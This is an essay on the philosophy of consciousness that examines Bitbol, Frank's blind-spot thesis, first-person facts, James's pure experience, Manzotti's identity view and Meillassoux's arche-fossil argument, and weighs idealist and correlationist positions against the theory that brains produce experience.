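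Bitbol rejects two ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is the Russellian monists' idea that matter has a hidden inner nature, which Chalmers and the philosopher Galen Strawson have both suggested in some form. Bitbol thinks this explains experience by assuming more of it, because experience is the only example of such a nature that anyone can describe. The other is phenomenal structuralism, whose supporters, he argues, have turned the limits of a method into a claim about what exists.

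The history is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Scientists can leave something out while they build a theory and return to it later. Physicists set felt warmth aside to define temperature, and can now use temperature to explain much about felt warmth. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because metal draws heat from the hand faster. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot. This doesn't explain why warmth feels like anything, but to conclude that no scientific explanation could, Bitbol needs the further premise that experience is more than structure, which Chalmers also needed in the structure-and-dynamics argument. The history of the thermometer doesn't support that premise, and anyone who already accepts the premise doesn't need the history to reach Bitbol's conclusion.

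Bitbol holds that experience is primary in method, because all research, including research on the brain, begins with somebody's experience and has to return to it. He asks whether the world also consists of experience, but is "reluctant to take this additional step". He thinks his arguments against one theory of what exists are not enough to establish another.

Scientists already decline to ask why there is a physical universe, and Bitbol recommends that they also decline the wider question of why there is experience of one. He also wants them to study experience as carefully as they study the brain, a programme that the neuroscientist Francisco Varela named *neurophenomenology*. Among the work Bitbol cites is a project on epilepsy, in which Claire Petitmengin and colleagues asked whether patients' detailed descriptions of the time before a seizure could help to detect its early signs. A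 production theorist could welcome such research. Giving up the question is harder, because doctors still need to know which of their unresponsive patients are having experiences, and a theory of why experience occurs where it does would help them.

### The blind spot

In *Why Science Hasn't Solved Consciousness (Yet)*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks that experience is the blind spot of science, like the small area in everyone's field of vision where they see nothing and hardly anyone notices. He developed the idea with the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson in their book *The Blind Spot* (2024). Frank also uses the history of the thermometer, in which people replaced the warmth they had felt with degrees on a scale, and then took the degrees to be more real than the warmth. He calls this mistake a "surreptitious substitution", a phrase he takes from Husserl.

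Frank says that "there is, of course, a world without us" and that denying it would be nonsense. But he also calls the scientist's impersonal view of that world a very useful fiction. The two statements are compatible if only the *view* is fictional. Nobody has ever looked at the Earth from no position, yet it is true for people in every position that the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across. An impersonal description doesn't need an impersonal observer, so the blind spot is no reason to doubt what physicists say about a world without us.

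Frank then defends the *enactive* approach, which Varela and Thompson helped found. On this approach, experience is something a whole living body does as it maintains itself and deals with its surroundings, and Frank thinks that even single cells may have basic sentience. He may be right, but the blind spot doesn't favour this theory over its rivals, since all of them start from somebody's experience. If experience comes with life, it also belongs to certain objects and began at a certain time, so objects still came before subjects even though Frank has replaced the brain with the organism.

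### First-person facts

The claim that all knowledge starts from experience leaves open what exists, a question DeBrota and List (2026) take up in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*. Suppose Ann is looking at a red cup while Beth, in another room, is looking at a blue wall. It is true for everyone that Ann is seeing a red cup. Ann can also say "I am seeing a red cup", which is true for her and false for Beth. Most philosophers regard Ann's sentence as just her way of stating the fact that is true for everyone. But some think it expresses a further, *first-person* fact. They argue that a complete list of who is seeing what would not tell me which person on it I am.

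DeBrota and List show that first-person facts are hard to fit into the usual scientific picture, which they call *objectivism*. It combines three claims: there is one world, the facts in it are consistent with one another, and they hold absolutely, not just relative to something. If Ann's first-person fact and Beth's both belong to such a world, then "I am seeing a red cup" and "I am not seeing a red cup" are both true in it. To avoid this contradiction, we have to give up either first-person facts or at least one of the three claims.

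| Claim to give up | What is left | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| There are first-person facts | The usual picture, which physicalists share with Chalmers | No fact about which person I am |
| There is more than one subject | A world with me as its only subject | Other people's experience is not real |
| Facts hold outright | "I am seeing a red cup" holds relative to Ann | Still no fact about which person I am, and no account of what a subject is |
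| Facts are consistent | One world in fragments that conflict | The world as a whole is incoherent |
| There is one world | A separate subjective world for each subject | Many worlds in place of one |

They find a parallel in quantum mechanics. Measurements on pairs of widely separated particles agree more closely than they could if three assumptions all held: a measurement in one place doesn't affect the result in the other, the experimenters' choice of what to measure is independent of the particles, and every result is an objective fact. Physicists who keep the first two have to weaken the third, and some already say that a result is a fact only relative to the system that interacts with the particle. Others give up one of the first two instead, so quantum mechanics adds to the case against objectivism only for people who already favor an interpretation that weakens the third. Bitbol's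 further argument, that modern physics no longer describes a solid matter from which consciousness could emerge, also depends on which interpretation one chooses.

The assumption that there are first-person facts is the most doubtful part. If a shopping centre map has an arrow marked "you are here", a copy without the arrow is less useful but leaves out nothing about the building. "I am Ann" may likewise help Ann to use the list of facts without adding to it. People who find it obvious that the list leaves out the most important fact won't accept the comparison, and no experiment could settle the matter. But even if there are first-person facts, brains may still come first, because after an injury to the relevant part of her cortex, Ann could no longer truly say that she was seeing red.

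### One thing in two histories

Six years after his lecture on immortality, James argued in *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?* (1904) that experience does not have two parts, one of which could come before the other. He held that the word "consciousness" stands for a function, knowing, and not for an entity. He rejected the common view that the contents of experience could in principle be separated from consciousness, as pigment can be separated from oil in paint. He used paint to illustrate his own view instead. In a pot in a shop, paint is something to sell, while on a canvas the same paint represents part of a scene. It differs in the two cases only because of what surrounds it.

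James asked his readers to consider the room they were sitting in, which has a place both in the history of the house and in the reader's biography. In the history of the house, it has stood for thirty years, and it would take an earthquake or a gang of men to destroy it. In the reader's biography, it may have appeared only that day, and it vanishes when the reader's eyes close. Fire would burn the room in the house, but the reader can imagine fire that leaves it unharmed. James concluded that this is one room, not a physical room and a separate mental one, and that it belongs to both histories as a point where two lines cross belongs to both lines. He called what the room consists of *pure experience*, and held that it is neither subject nor object when it occurs and that people sort it into one or the other afterwards.

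If James was right, it is a mistake to ask how the brain produces experience or lets it in. The brain would itself be pure experience, which we call physical because of its connections with skulls, blood and scalpels. The theory is appealing because it fits the way we seem to see a room itself and not a picture of it. But the room in James's example has stood for thirty years, and for most of that time it was often empty. If it consisted of experience when it was empty, James needs to explain whose experience it was, and if it was nobody's, it's hard to say how it differed from matter. If it consisted only of experiences that someone *could* have had by going in, something must have made those experiences possible, and an ordinary material room would explain that well.

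Bitbol has a different objection to theories that treat the two poles as equal. In his view, their supporters have to imagine themselves above both poles, whereas anyone thinking about the matter is always at the subject pole. He is right about where the thinker is, but this doesn't refute the theories. A map of the solar system can be accurate even though the people who drew it never left Earth.

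The philosopher Riccardo Manzotti brings subject and object together in another way, by saying that the experience of a thing *is* the thing. In a conversation with the novelist Tim Parks, he imagines a switchboard with two switches. One sets subject and object as separate or identical, and the other sets the subject as physical or non-physical. Manzotti and Parks go through the four settings:

- Separate and non-physical gives Descartes's soul.
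- Separate and physical gives the view of most neuroscientists, who place the subject in the brain.
- Identical and non-physical gives Berkeley's idealism.
- Identical and physical gives Manzotti's own view, on which a person's experience of an apple is the apple on the table.

His reason is that only the apple has the right properties. It is round, red and shiny, and neurons, light rays and eye movements are not. He accepts that we need a brain and eyes to see an apple, but he compares them to the pot a cook needs to make spaghetti, which is not itself the spaghetti. The apple we experience is relative to the body. Our eyes pick out some of its features, our hands others, and a snail's body would pick out different ones again. When we shut our eyes, the apple we saw is no longer part of our experience, although we can still feel a smooth, solid one.

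On this view, the brain doesn't need to produce or transmit experience, but the reason given is weak, because an experience of something round needn't be round. A written description of an apple can be accurate without being red or shiny, and the same might be true of a brain process that represents an apple. Parks objects that memories, dreams, hallucinations and pains seem to have no external object. Manzotti has argued elsewhere that dreams and hallucinations consist of things the person met earlier, in new combinations. That may work for a dream about a dead friend, but it's much harder to believe about a patient who sees a flash each time a surgeon switches on a current, because the timing of the flash depends on the current and not on anything in the patient's past.

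### An Earth that nobody saw

People who put objects first can accept that experience comes first in the order of knowing but deny that it comes first in the order of being. A walker who finds prints in the snow learns about the fox from the prints, and then explains the prints by the fox. This isn't circular, because the prints are her evidence for the fox and the fox is their cause. A neuroscientist can likewise learn about brains through her experiences and then explain experiences by brains. So we need a further premise to get from "we know brains only through experience" to either "brains can't explain experience" or "brains depend on experience to exist". The simplest premise that would do is that nothing exists unless it appears to someone, and the age of the Earth seems to be a strong reason to reject it.

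Uranium-238 decays into lead, and half of any quantity does so in about 4.5 billion years. If a crystal formed with no lead in it and now has one lead atom from this decay for every atom of uranium-238, it is about 4.5 billion years old. The philosopher Quentin Meillassoux calls evidence of this kind an *arche-fossil*, which means a present object that tells us about a time before there was any life. In *After Finitude* (2006), he used it against what he calls *correlationism*, the view that we have access only to thought and being in relation to each other, and never to either on its own. He had in mind most philosophers since Kant, including the phenomenologists. The argument comes down to two claims:

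1. Without subjects, there is no world.
2. Subjects came into being in the world.

Meillassoux thought correlationists had to accept a claim that seems to rule out a world existing before subjects. But every educated person accepts that subjects came into the world, which means the world was there before them. He compared correlationists to the creationists who think God made the Earth 6,000 years ago and put misleading rocks in it to test our faith.

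Nobody was watching the craters on the far side of the Moon either, but correlationists can say that anyone who had gone there would have seen them. Meillassoux replies that the ancient Earth is a different problem because it existed before there was any perception, while an unseen crater is only a gap in what subjects perceive.

Muller (2020), in *The Paradox of the Arche-fossil*, concludes that the argument fails because the word "is" is ambiguous. It refers to the present in "the kettle is hot" but to no time at all in "seven is a prime number". If "there is no world without subjects" means that there is no world at any time when there are no subjects, it contradicts the claim that the world existed before life. But followers of Kant hold that time belongs to the world as it appears to subjects, so they can't say that the whole world starts or stops at a time. They can say only that there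 is a world, in the timeless sense, if and only if there is a subject somewhere in its space and time. That is compatible with billions of years without life. Similarly, a first-person story needs a narrator, but the narrator can describe what happened before she was born.

Meillassoux anticipated the charge that he confused two levels. He answered that a subject must have a body, and that bodies come into being at particular times. Muller's version allows for this, because it requires only an embodied subject at some time and place. A contradiction follows only if there must be subjects at every moment, and no correlationist has to believe that. In his reply about the first eye, Schopenhauer similarly made the whole past depend on a subject who appeared late.

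Muller shows that correlationism is consistent with an old Earth, and he doesn't refute realism. But suppose the chemistry on the young Earth had gone slightly differently and life had never begun here or anywhere else. Most of us would say Earth would then have been a lifeless planet. On the weaker principle, there would have been no planet, because there would have been no world in space and time. A Kantian can add that reality as it is in itself would still have existed, but this reality has no oceans or rocks. Realists have a simpler account, in which the planet was there and life either began on it or did not. This simplicity is a reason to prefer realism, though it doesn't prove realism true.

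### The phenomenologists' replies

The dispute is older than Meillassoux's book. In a Paris café in 1951, the English philosopher A. J. Ayer argued with the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty and others about whether the sun existed before there were human beings. In a passage that Muller quotes, Merleau-Ponty wrote that the nebula, the cloud of gas from which the Earth formed, is not behind us but "in front of us in the cultural world". He meant that words like "nebula" and "before" get their meaning from the world we already live in. He also denied that consciousness makes up the world, and said that it always finds itself already at work there.

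He was probably right about where the words get their meaning, but this doesn't settle what existed before people did. People invented the word "dinosaur" and give it its meaning, but dinosaurs were laying eggs long before there were people. Martin Heidegger, whose work influenced Merleau-Ponty, seems to have allowed for this. He said in his lectures that things are what they are even if there are no human beings, although he held that there is "being" only as long as human beings exist. His interpreters still disagree about whether the two statements are consistent.

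More recent replies differ in how much they concede. Muller reads Ted Toadvine as accepting that there was no world before human beings, the conclusion Meillassoux thought absurd. Harald Wiltsche argues that phenomenologists can answer the argument as it stands, but that a modified version is a more serious threat and forces them to say what they think of the natural sciences. His own answer draws on the view that a good scientific theory has to be right only about what people can observe. On that view, a phenomenologist can use geologists' dates without taking them as the literal truth about a time with no observers, though most geologists would want to claim more for them.

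Muller thinks that an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson is a more serious problem for correlationists. Correlationists distinguish reality from the world as we conceive it, which suggests that other creatures might conceive reality in a wholly different way. Davidson argued that we could make sense of such a creature's thoughts only by translating them into ours, and then its way of conceiving reality would not be wholly different. If he was right, the distinction makes little sense. But Muller notes that the argument would also count against realists who rely on the same distinction.

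### From an old Earth to the production theory

Even if the realists are right about the young Earth, they need another premise to conclude that brains produce experience. We can infer from the rocks that there were no animals, but not that there was no experience of any kind. Kastrup accepts that the planet is older than any organism, and holds that it was then a process in the universal mind. A panpsychist accepts the same dates and thinks that the rocks had some faint experience. No fossil evidence supports either view, but neither requires disputing any measurement.

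A production theorist must therefore add that experience occurs only where there are nervous systems, or something like them. The evidence for this comes from the effects of brain injuries, electrodes and anaesthetics, and does not depend on the age of the Earth. The chronology does give production theorists one advantage, because all the experience that anyone has been able to check belongs to creatures that appeared late in a long physical history, as we would expect if nervous systems produce it. Idealists and panpsychists can accommodate this order, but they could have accommodated a world in which minds came first just as easily.
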